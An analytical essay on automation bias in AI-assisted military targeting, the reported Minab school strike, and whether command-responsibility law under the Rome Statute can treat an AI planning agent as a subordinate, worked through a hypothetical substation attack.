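People also defer to machines when deciding whether to kill. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked 558 people in two experiments to decide from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their first judgement 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were civilians with no training for the task, and they could not look at the image again.

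Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from an AI's errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has taken a two-day course on the brigade's new agent might therefore be among the most likely to rely on it too much.

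There is less experimental evidence on serving military personnel. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report that people in high-stakes operational settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong, but that range is hard to use without knowing who the people were and what they were doing. The best-known military case is an accident in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

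Most of these experiments involved quick decisions by one person, whereas a brigade staff may have hours and can ask other people. In all of them, though, the evidence against the machine was in front of the subjects or had just been. A reviewer at the river had no such evidence at hand, so even one with no automation bias could miss the hospital. Automation bias matters there because it stops people from looking for evidence elsewhere. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may invite this kind of deference.

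Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested 199 people on a nutrition task with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Making them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice, reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, though participants liked these designs least. This suggests that a brigade's reviewer should trace the effects of each target before seeing the agent's scores. An officer who has already read that the substation leads by 18 points to 7 will probably look less hard for a reason to reject it.

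Human review does not always improve a plan. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. If an agent is better than its reviewers at ordinary planning, their changes may make its plans worse. Reviewers are more useful when they have knowledge the agent lacks, such as an engineer's knowledge of the town.

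### Two hundred plans a day

Even good reviewers let some unlawful plans through if there are enough plans. Suppose an army's headquarters review 200 plans a day, 1% of the plans are unlawful and the reviewers catch 90% of those. The number of unlawful plans that they approve each day is

200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.2

or about one every five days.

A more thorough review would catch more unlawful plans, but it takes longer. Reviewing 200 plans a day at an hour each would take 20 officers working ten hours a day. At five minutes each, two officers could do it, but they would catch fewer of the unlawful plans. If two of each day's plans were unlawful and the officers caught only half of such plans, they would approve an average of one unlawful plan a day.

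False alarms make review harder. If reviewers also object to 5% of the lawful plans, they object to about ten lawful plans a day and fewer than two unlawful ones. Most of their objections would be mistaken, and commanders in a hurry might start to ignore them.

The 90% average can also hide a pattern in what reviewers miss. They might catch every plan that would openly strike a school but miss every plan whose harm depends on a connection missing from the data. If one unlawful plan in ten is of the second kind, the catch rate is 90%, and all the unlawful plans that get through resemble option C. A second reviewer reading the same file would not stop any of them.

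Real campaigns already move at this speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures do not measure how much attention each target received. Many people work on targets in parallel, and staffs may have studied some of them for years, but that earlier work does not protect against error if nobody checks the target's entry again.

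### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children, and counts range from at least 156, in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), to at least 175, which the International Commission of Jurists (2026) gave to the UN Human Rights Council.

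The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible for the strike on a school in Iran, and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. The military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by late September, though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, although members of Congress had demanded in July that it do so (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

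Accounts largely agree that American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard after it had become a school. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that officers at Central Command created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

AI's part is much less clear. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that officials have said the military used Maven in the campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Their statements don't establish what Maven contributed to this strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg also cited officials involved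 in the unreleased review who listed over-reliance on AI among several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays this in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, whose headline goes further than the findings.

Pentagon officials answer that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. Some told the New York Times that the bombing was "human error" whatever the investigation found about AI. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not the result of an inquiry.

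These positions could both be true, since a person may have approved the strike and also relied too much on a recommendation. It is unknown whether the recommendation made a difference. If the school was already on a target list as a military site, officers might have attacked it without any AI. It would help to know what the approving officers saw, how long they had to decide and whether anyone asked how old the record was.

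The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for the congressional hearing on 16 September, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control when AI shortens the time available to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, but it is not evidence of what happened at Minab.

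The legal dispute is partly about the difference between carelessness and crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It noted that the United States had not answered its questions. Opinio Juris calls the mission's war-crimes analysis unconvincing, although it says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. One difficulty is that firing an accurate missile at a building that officers wrongly believed to be military looks more like a failure to verify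 the target than an attack launched without regard to what it would hit. New evidence about what those officers knew could change that assessment.

The error at Minab belongs to the second step of the review described above. The American databases contained false information about a building, which is easier to find than the fact missing from the agent's data at the river, because somebody can look at the building. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, says he would have expected someone to ask whether the building was still a military target and, even if it was, whether there were civilians in it. He says nobody did that work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon had ended a programme that called for mapping civilian presence before attacks.

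The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staffs also have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, and more public information to check them against. These checks could well have identified the school, which had probably left traces on public maps. They would help less with a substation whose customers don't appear on any map. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to change any old entry it flags.

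## Whether an AI agent counts as a subordinate who can commit a crime

Suppose 40 people in the town have died and a prosecutor wants to charge the brigade commander as a superior. Before addressing what the commander knew, the prosecutor has to show that the commander had subordinates and that at least one of them committed a crime. Whether the prosecutor can show this depends on how the brigade carried out option C.

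### Three versions of the attack

- *The knowing crew.* Soldiers destroy the substation with explosives. Their sergeant has talked to the site's engineer and knows that the hospital and the waterworks depend on it, roughly how many people will die, and how little the delay is worth by comparison. The sergeant sets off the charges anyway.
- *The split task.* The agent divides option C among three crews. One cuts a reserve line so that the enemy cannot restore its power, and notices that the line also runs to the hospital, which still has its main supply. Another collects diesel from a depot and learns that the hospital's generators use the same depot. The third blows up the substation, which its orders describe as the enemy's power supply. Between them, the crews know enough to see that the hospital will go dark, but nobody knows all of it.
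- *The drones.* Once the commander has approved option C, the agent sends the task to armed drones, which destroy the substation without any further human decision.

Command responsibility works normally for the crew that knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The commander can give these soldiers orders, call them back and have them arrested, so effective control is easy to prove. The sergeant committed the underlying crime by launching the attack with that knowledge. The commander's order would hardly be a defence, because the sergeant knew the facts that made it unlawful. The prosecutor can then move on to the commander's own knowledge and failure to act. It doesn't matter that software designed the plan, since a captain could have designed the same one.

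The prosecutor might prefer to charge the commander directly for ordering the attack. But a commander who expected one civilian death did not have the knowledge that this crime requires. Prosecutors have often had a similar problem, and Spadaro describes superior responsibility as a fall-back for cases where they cannot prove that a leader was directly involved.

With the split task, the soldiers are just as clearly the commander's subordinates, but none of them has a guilty mind. The prosecutor cannot establish one by combining what the three crews knew, because a criminal court considers each person's knowledge separately. With the drones, no human acts after the commander's approval. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this a "mens rea gap", in which the system executes the attack but cannot form criminal intent. The prosecutor then has to persuade the court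 that the software is a subordinate that committed a crime, or find a guilty person elsewhere.

### Effective control over a person and over software

A useful list of the signs of effective control comes from the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges at the International Criminal Court (2016) compiled the list from the case law of other courts and convicted Bemba as a commander. Appeals judges at the International Criminal Court (2018) reversed the conviction by three votes to two, so the trial judgment has to be used with some care. But they based the reversal on the scope of the charges and on the measures Bemba had taken to deal with the crimes, and did not reject the list.

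| Sign of effective control | Does it make sense for a planning agent? |
|---|---|
| The commander's official position and actual tasks | Yes, but this describes the commander and not the agent |
| Power to issue orders | Partly: the agent receives objectives but has no duty to obey |
| Capacity to ensure compliance | Partly: the staff can set limits and check the output |
| Power to reassign units or change the command structure | Partly: the army can move the agent to another headquarters, as it can any equipment |
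| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to start investigations | Replacing and removing make sense, promoting and disciplining do not, and an investigation could only look for a fault |
| Authority to send forces into action and withdraw them | Yes, in the sense of switching the agent on and off |
| Control over the means of war, such as communications and weapons | Yes: the commander can cut the agent's links to the drones |
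| Control over finances | Hardly: nobody pays the agent |
| Capacity to represent the forces in negotiations | No |
| Representing the ideology of the movement the subordinates follow | No |

About seven of the ten signs make at least some sense for software. This supports *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), which argues that most of the signs can apply to a machine. The paper is about software that finds and attacks targets in computer networks by itself. Its example is Stuxnet, a worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The facility had no internet connection, so the worm could not communicate with its operators once inside.

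Buchan and Tsagourias hold that the relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" the one between a commander and soldiers. Soldiers make their own decisions, but within a system of orders, training, supervision and legal authority that limits what they may decide. An autonomous weapon also operates within that system. The army controls soldiers through personal and institutional means and weapons through technical ones, which Buchan and Tsagourias regard as a difference of method. Whether the control is effective depends on the weapon's design. If the software can attack only listed targets for a limited time, and the commander can watch it and abort, the commander has effective control. If it acts too fast for the commander to follow, or on a network the commander cannot reach, control becomes doubtful and a court would have to examine the facts.

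The Bemba trial judges treated disregard of orders as a sign that control is missing. But Buchan and Tsagourias think a machine that does something its commander did not expect is executing the order differently, not disregarding it, because it processes the information differently, and that it stays within the commander's control. In their view, only a "rogue" weapon, which pursues a goal outside the framework of command, is beyond that control. On this approach, the brigade commander probably had effective control over the planning agent at the river. The agent worked within its instructions, and the commander could have rejected option C, asked for other options or switched the agent off.

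A difficulty with this approach is that effective control is easiest to establish when software is restricted and predictable, and so least like a soldier. As software becomes more independent, the comparison with a soldier becomes more natural, but the control that the doctrine requires weakens.

Spadaro rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates altogether. Some signs of subordination fit these weapons, since armies can replace, redirect and withdraw them, but armies do the same with every weapon they own. The signs that would distinguish a subordinate, such as promotion, discipline and ideology, make sense only for people. Spadaro mainly argues that controlling a tool differs in kind from controlling a person. Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates", which lawyers understand as people in organised units. Training assumes that the trainee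 has common sense and a basic morality. Commanders delegate authority to another responsible human, whom they must still oversee, and a machine cannot take on that responsibility.

Buchan and Tsagourias could answer that a planning agent, unlike a howitzer, interprets its instructions. That difference is real, but it isn't enough to make the agent a subordinate. A military dog also interprets instructions, and its handler can train, reward, correct and withdraw it. A dog fits some of the signs of a subordinate better than software does, yet no court would treat the handler as the dog's superior in criminal law.

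The positions states have agreed on autonomous weapons support the same conclusion. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have affirmed that these systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. This places the machine inside the system of command, which might give Buchan and Tsagourias some support, but rifles are also inside that system and are not subordinates. Spadaro adds that the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons under the same treaty warned in 2019 against treating them as if they were human.

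The trial judges treated their ten signs more as evidence of control than as a legal definition, so counting them cannot settle the dispute. The test remains the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, and the judges added that even substantial influence over the forces is not enough. That limit matters for the company that built the agent, which may have shaped option C more than anyone in the brigade did. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat an outside programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, where the programmer and the operational commander jointly control the system. They exclude manufacturers and developers, who do not decide when to use the system or what to attack.

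### Whether software can commit the underlying crime

Even if the agent were a subordinate, it would also have to commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways to meet this requirement.

One approach is to find a guilty mind in the software. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under one proposal, a weapon is aware of a circumstance when it senses or recognises it, and of a consequence when its code predetermines that consequence. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reports a similar proposal by Gabriel Hallevy for "algorithmic mens rea", meaning patterns of behaviour in code that mirror human intent, especially where a system keeps targeting protected people.

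Spadaro objects that a guilty mind implies blame, and that blame applies only to humans. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), on criminal law in general, also rules out holding AI agents responsible, partly because it would be hard to give them traceable identities and to assign them intent and legal personhood. But in the river case the prosecutor would lose even under the generous definition, because an agent that expected one civilian death was not aware, in whatever sense software can be aware, of the harm that made the attack excessive.

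The other way, which Buchan and Tsagourias prefer, is to drop the guilty mind. They argue that the outward act (*actus reus*) is enough to make a commander responsible, and put forward four reasons:

1. A commander must step in before a crime is complete, and investigate afterwards, without knowing who the culprits are or what they were thinking.
2. Courts apply the doctrine to every form of participation in a crime, and also to inchoate crimes, which are offences such as attempts that the offender has not completed.
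3. A commander remains responsible when the subordinate has an excuse.
4. They see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, so the subordinate's guilt matters less.

The first reason fails because the duty to act is different from the conditions for a conviction. A commander who hears of a possible massacre must try to stop it before anyone has proved what the soldiers intend. But if nobody committed a crime, the court cannot hold the commander responsible as a superior. The trial judges in the Bemba case required that the forces had "actually committed" crimes. The second reason seems to support the opposite conclusion, because an attempt consists largely of intention, with only part of the outward act.

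The argument from excuses is much better. Suppose a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians, and the commander could have prevented it but did nothing. A court may excuse the soldier, but few people would want it to excuse the commander. Buchan and Tsagourias contrast this with self-defence, which makes the killing lawful, so the commander has no wrongful act to prevent. They infer that command responsibility requires a wrongful act but not a blameworthy subordinate. A machine can commit the wrongful act, for example by attacking a civilian network.

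Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional. The law addresses its rules to soldiers in general and excuses a few who cannot meet them. A machine can never form a guilty mind, so treating it as excused would turn the exception into the rule. Spadaro also cites the lawyer Chantal Meloni, who thinks that when a subordinate is excused, a superior can still be responsible for failing to prevent the act or refer it to the authorities, partly because the authorities decide whether the excuse is valid. With software, they have no such decision to make.

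The crime at the river is also difficult for the outward-act approach. Buchan and Tsagourias have in mind cases like an attack directed at civilians, which looks wrong from the outside. An observer can't see in the same way that an attack on a substation the enemy uses is unlawful, because that depends on what the attacker should have expected. Without the mental element, it is just an attack on a military objective in which many civilians died. The approach could therefore make a commander responsible for a subordinate's "crime" that didn't even breach IHL.

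### The Orić appeal

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) dealt with a missing finding of guilt in the case of Naser Orić, who commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, which Serb forces besieged in 1992 and 1993. In the town's police station and another building, guards and outsiders beat Serb prisoners, some of them to death. In 2006 the trial judges convicted Orić of failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment, and sentenced him to two years in prison.

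The trial judges found that Orić controlled the military police, who were responsible for the prisoners, but they did not find that the killers were his subordinates. The only culpable member of the military police they identified was its commander, Atif Krdžić. They called Krdžić responsible for the guards' acts and omissions, and observed that his "conspicuous absence" coincided with more killings, but they did not explain what crime he had committed or how.

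In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008), the appeals judges tried to work out the missing explanation. They asked whether the trial judges had found that Krdžić committed the crimes by omission, encouraged them by tacit approval, or assisted them by failing to act, but could not find a sufficient basis for any of these. For instance, the trial judges had not established that his absence had a substantial effect on the crimes or that he knew it assisted them. The appeals judges therefore overturned Orić's convictions, although there was no doubt that prisoners had died.

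They also stated the general rule. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the subordinate is criminally responsible, *in addition to* proving the superior-subordinate relationship, the superior's knowledge and the superior's failure to act. A court may not need the subordinate's name, but it must establish that a culpable subordinate existed. The fact that commanders need not know who the culprits are does not remove this requirement.

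The ruling also weakens the prosecution's case in the split-task version. Although the trial judges had described the military police as a body with duties and responsibilities, the appeals judges still looked for culpable members. A court that followed the appeals judges could not treat the brigade as guilty on the ground that its three crews jointly knew enough.

Buchan and Tsagourias could try to distinguish the case. It does not cleanly test whether an outward act is enough, because the missing findings concerned what Krdžić did as well as what he knew. The ICTY's rulings also do not bind the International Criminal Court. However, that court's trial judges cited the requirement of culpable subordinates with approval in the Bemba case. Buchan and Tsagourias have less authority for the view that committing a crime means only doing the forbidden act. They cite a passage of the 2006 Orić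 trial judgment that refers to the prosecution's brief.

Orić also weakens Buchan and Tsagourias's fourth reason, which relies on ICTY judgments that treated command responsibility as a commander's own neglect of duty. The same tribunal also required a criminally responsible subordinate. Even if the commander's offence is neglect, that neglect must relate to a crime committed by somebody else.

### The duty to punish

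Article 28 requires commanders to repress crimes as well as prevent them, and the Bemba trial judges held that repressing crimes includes punishing those who committed them. Commanders who have disciplinary power must use it, while those who don't may have to propose a sanction to someone who does, or send the case to the judicial authorities with whatever evidence they could find. Sending the case to an authority that does not function may not be enough. A commander also cannot make up for failing to prevent a crime by punishing the culprits later.

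Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the dictionary meanings that the judges gave for "repress", such as "restrain" or "hold back". A commander could do this to software by patching it, sending it back to the programmers or withdrawing it until they have repaired it. A brigade should do all of this after an attack like the one at the river. But the judges also said that the duties to punish and to refer exist to bring offenders to justice, and repairing an agent does not do that.

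Effective control means the material ability to carry out a superior's duties. A commander can never punish software or send it for trial, and Spadaro concludes that this alone prevents software from being a subordinate. This argument is weaker than Spadaro's others. The judges defined control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them *or* submit the matter to the authorities, so a commander who could have stopped the software seems to meet the definition. The law also requires only measures within a commander's power, so a duty that is impossible to carry out might not apply. The argument is still convincing in one respect, because two of the duties assume an offender whom somebody can bring to justice. Software can never be such an offender, unlike a soldier, who may escape punishment in a particular case by deserting or dying.

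States could change this by making software a legal person. Some already treat companies as legal persons, and American courts can fine a convicted company, though the punishment ultimately falls on the people behind it. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon would serve any purpose of punishment. This goes slightly too far, because deactivation does prevent the weapon from doing more harm, although unloading a gun also does this and is not a punishment. The International Criminal Court cannot currently try software, because its founding treaty gives it jurisdiction only over natural persons, meaning human beings.

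### An agent that only plans

Both articles are about weapons, and a planning agent is not one. Drinkall notes that decision-support systems are often peripheral to debates about human control, although they can shape command. Some of the articles' arguments therefore need adjusting. For example, the argument that a system cannot be a subordinate because the law already classes it as a weapon would not be enough for a planning agent.

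Spadaro's main arguments do not depend on that classification. A planning agent has no legal duties, cannot form a guilty mind and cannot go to prison, whether or not it fires anything. The same is true of a missile, a computer worm, a timetabling program and software in general.

An agent that receives a commander's intent, proposes options and issues tasks does the work of a staff officer. It fits into a command system much more naturally than Stuxnet did, and in that respect the comparison with a soldier is more attractive. But the outward-act approach is weaker for a planner, because the demolition crew carries out the destruction in the split-task version and the drones do so in the other. The agent's part would have to count as planning, ordering or assisting a crime. A plan to blow up a substation that supplies the enemy looks like ordinary staff work, and only what the planner knows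 about the consequences could make it criminal.

People also make decisions between a plan and an attack, and any of them might know enough to be guilty. A prosecutor therefore has more opportunities to apply command responsibility to plans than to weapons, unless each person sees only a fragment of the plan, as the three crews did.

Spadaro clearly has the better case under present law. The treaties refer to persons and forces, the Orić judges required a criminally responsible subordinate, and the outward-act approach fits disproportionate attacks badly. Buchan and Tsagourias have the appealing aim of making commanders as answerable for dangerous software as they are for dangerous soldiers. But they concede that the doctrine would need "adjustments and interpretative refinement", and these changes are large enough to look more like an amendment, which is a matter for states.

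### The staff officer as the guilty subordinate

If the agent cannot be the guilty subordinate, the staff officer who ran it might be. This officer is human and under the commander's effective control, so the only question at this stage is whether the officer committed a crime.

In ICTY case law, a superior can be responsible for a subordinate who planned, instigated, ordered or assisted a crime without physically carrying it out. The Orić judges held that it does not matter if the subordinate acted through intermediaries. The judges were considering human intermediaries, but an officer who uses software and drones as instruments should be in no better position than one who uses other soldiers.

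Suppose the officer had read an engineer's note listing the hospital and the waterworks among the substation's customers, and had understood that dozens of people would die. Suppose also that the officer left the note out of the agent's data because including it would have moved option C from first place to last. This officer has probably committed the underlying crime, or at least assisted it. That would solve the prosecutor's problem in both the split-task and the drone versions, even if the crews were innocent and the agent was only an instrument.

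More likely, the officer uploaded an incomplete map and never thought about the hospital, in which case there is no crime. In the Lieber Institute essay, Boothby gives the example of a junior team member who loads a wrong coordinate through a moment's inattention. He asks on what basis responsibility should pass up the chain of command if nobody senior could have checked the work in time. He also cites a rule from the Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law, that everyone involved in operations with highly automated or autonomous weapons is responsible for their own role. The same principle suits planning software and would support disciplining or retraining the officer, but it does not make a careless upload a war crime.

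An officer who suspected that something was missing and did not ask falls between these two. National law might treat this as recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and taking it anyway. But Zamani notes that the Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, and that the International Criminal Court has declined to extend it to people who merely accept a risk. Spadaro reports that the appeals judges have required virtual certainty about the consequences, and an officer who thinks the map may have gaps is far from virtually certain that 40 people will die.

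A second attack could change the result. Spadaro argues that when a malfunction causes the first unlawful attack, the operator may have committed no crime, and therefore neither has the superior, but both are then on notice. If the officer used the same agent a week later to plan an attack on another substation, and still did not ask what it supplied, a claim of ignorance would be much less believable. A court would still need proof of what the officer knew about that second attack.

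The officer who hid the engineer's note committed the crime the prosecutor needs, but also deceived the commander, which makes it harder to prove that the commander knew, or should have known, about it. Although the same 40 people died in the careless officer's case, that officer committed no crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

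## What the commander knew, should have known and could have prevented

In both versions of this case, the prosecutor has already proved that a subordinate committed a crime. In the *software version*, the court accepts that the agent is a subordinate and that its unlawful attack counts as a crime even without a guilty mind. In the *human version*, the staff officer deliberately kept the engineer's note out of the agent's data. The prosecutor still has to prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crime, failed to act, and thereby contributed to it.

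### Three standards of knowledge

A commander who knows that a crime is coming and does nothing meets the knowledge requirement for liability in every court that applies the doctrine. Prosecutors often have to prove knowledge from circumstances, such as the number of crimes, how long they went on and where the commander was at the time. Buchan and Tsagourias note that knowledge must then be the only reasonable inference. If an autonomous weapon sent its commander a report that it was about to attack a civilian network, a court could infer knowledge, but not if the reports were unintelligible or too long for anyone to handle. A line on page 300 of the planning agent's output that listed the hospital as a customer of the substation would not prove that the commander knew.

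Courts differ over commanders who did not know of their subordinates' crimes. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the superior "had reason to know". Superiors had no general duty to seek information, but they were liable if they ignored what they had. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, the judges asked whether the information was "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", according to the Case Matrix Network, a digest of international case law. The information did not have to contain details of the crimes, and reports that a soldier is violent or unstable can count.

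In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2008), the appeals judges considered how great the risk must be. Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in December 1991. The trial judges had held that he had to know of a "substantial likelihood" or a "clear and strong risk" that his forces would shell it unlawfully, not just that they might. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunals' successor, records that the appeals judges called this an error. Notice of a risk is enough if the information is sufficiently alarming.

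The Rome Statute sets a stricter standard for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known". In 2009 the pre-trial judges in the Bemba case interpreted this as a duty to find out what the troops are doing, even without a warning. On this reading, a commander can be liable for negligence. But Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the trial judges did not address the question, so the authority for this reading is weaker than one might expect.

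Civilian superiors have the most protection, because they must have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. If a warning was unread in a commander's inbox, the Yugoslavia tribunal would probably have treated it as information the commander had, and the International Criminal Court could find that the commander should have read it. A minister who never opened the same warning can hardly have consciously disregarded it.

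### Why an error rate is not knowledge of a crime

If 1% of an agent's plans are unlawful and a commander approves 300 plans in a month, the chance that at least one of them is unlawful is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The commander can be nearly certain that an unlawful plan will come up this month and still be 99% confident in each plan.

Courts do not require a commander to know about the specific crime, so the lack of a date and a target would not by itself defeat the prosecution. But a general rate of 1% is weak notice. Every army can expect some of its soldiers to commit crimes in a long war, and if that were enough, every commander would always be on notice. A pattern is more informative. Suppose testers gave the agent 40 problems involving electricity and water targets, and it overlooked indirect civilian deaths in 12 of them. The commander would then know which plans to worry about, including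 option C.

An error also differs from a crime. When the agent overlooks the hospital, officers who believe its estimate make an honest mistake. The distinction does not matter in the software version, where the court treats the unlawful attack as the crime, but it matters a great deal in the human version, because the agent's record is no evidence of whether a staff officer will hide a note. A complaint that this officer had already deleted inconvenient records would be much better evidence, because it would resemble a report that a soldier is violent.

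### Three states of knowledge at the river

The table applies the standards to the software version, where the prosecutor's case is easier. The civilian superior heads an agency that runs the software for the army.

| Before the attack | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known" | "Consciously disregarded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | No | Only if a reasonable commander would have tested the agent or asked about the substation | No |
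| Test report: 12 of 40 plans miss indirect deaths | Probably | Very probably | Doubtful, even if the superior read it |
| Similar incident last month | Very probably | Yes, unless somebody had fixed the fault | Possibly, if the superior knew and changed nothing |

If the agent has no known earlier failures, the older standard protects the commander, even if none are known only because nobody looked. Under the Rome Statute, the court would ask why nobody looked. Buchan and Tsagourias think a reasonable commander would not deploy an autonomous weapon without testing it, and the same should apply to a planner that proposes targets. If the brigade had tested the agent properly and found no failures, the commander would have a good defence.

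The test report should have prompted the commander to ask what the substation supplied. A commander who asked and got a wrong answer would be in a much better position than one who didn't ask. Buchan and Tsagourias would exculpate a commander whose assessment was mistaken but reasonable in the circumstances, for example because the utility's own map left out the hospital.

Suppose that last month the agent recommended an attack on a pumping station, and 11 patients died when a clinic lost its water. In the appeal of two Bosnian army officers, Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura, the ICTY (2008) held that a superior's knowledge of past offences does not by itself prove knowledge of later ones, but that it can be alarming enough to require an inquiry. Knowledge of the clinic deaths would probably meet that test, though the defence could object that the tribunal was discussing offences by soldiers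 and that a software error is not an offence.

The human version is harder to prove. Neither the test report nor the clinic would have alerted the commander to a dishonest officer, but both gave the commander reason to call the engineer, who had written the missing note. Under the "should have known" standard, the prosecutor could argue that a commander who made the obvious inquiry about the software would have discovered the crime as well. The Yugoslavia tribunal would probably have been less receptive to this argument, because the commander's information pointed to a different danger.

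### After a first failure

As Spadaro argues, a first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice. To avoid responsibility for a second unlawful attack, the superior may have to stand the system down until engineers have reprogrammed it.

An incident in one brigade may put commanders well beyond that brigade on notice. Akkuş (2023), in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*, suggests that unlawful conduct by one autonomous robot could count as a precedent for every robot with the same programming. This is sensible, since copies of an agent tend to fail in the same situations. But the clinic incident would be weaker evidence about a brigade whose copy had complete maps of the utilities. Under the older standard, a commander whom nobody told about the incident would not be on notice, so armies that want the argument to work need to share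 reports of failures.

Buchan and Tsagourias would count many other sources of notice, including errors in training exercises, technical reports, and defects that journalists or security companies reveal. In their view, a commander who does not install an available, more accurate version of the software may also be at fault if the old one causes excessive harm. Commanders who allow automatic updates must prevent any that could make the system less able to comply with the law. Notice of a fault still applies to a new model until somebody tests it, because the new model may have the same fault.

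Officers also change posts, and international courts have generally refused to hold new commanders responsible for failing to punish crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with this rule and argue that, in any case, it would not protect a new commander who knew what the software had done and used it again unchanged. The handover at the river should therefore include the file on the clinic.

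Standing down a planning agent is easier than standing down an air-defence weapon, which may be the only thing fast enough to stop a missile. A brigade still has officers who can plan, although they are slower and may be out of practice. The notice argument therefore places quite a heavy duty on commanders who use planning agents, but it does not apply to the first failure. If the river attack was the first, the commander was not on notice until after the 40 deaths.

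### What the law expects a commander to do

The trial judges in the Bemba case collected examples of measures that commanders can take to prevent crimes. Spadaro adapts these measures to autonomous weapons, as do Buchan and Tsagourias, and most of them have a counterpart for a planning agent.

| Measure | With soldiers | With a planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach them IHL | Teach the staff what the agent tends to miss and how to switch it off |
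| Reports | Obtain reports on whether operations were lawful | Compare the agent's estimates of civilian harm with what happened |
| Orders | Issue orders aimed at the particular crime | Forbid attacks on utilities until a named officer has found out what they supply |
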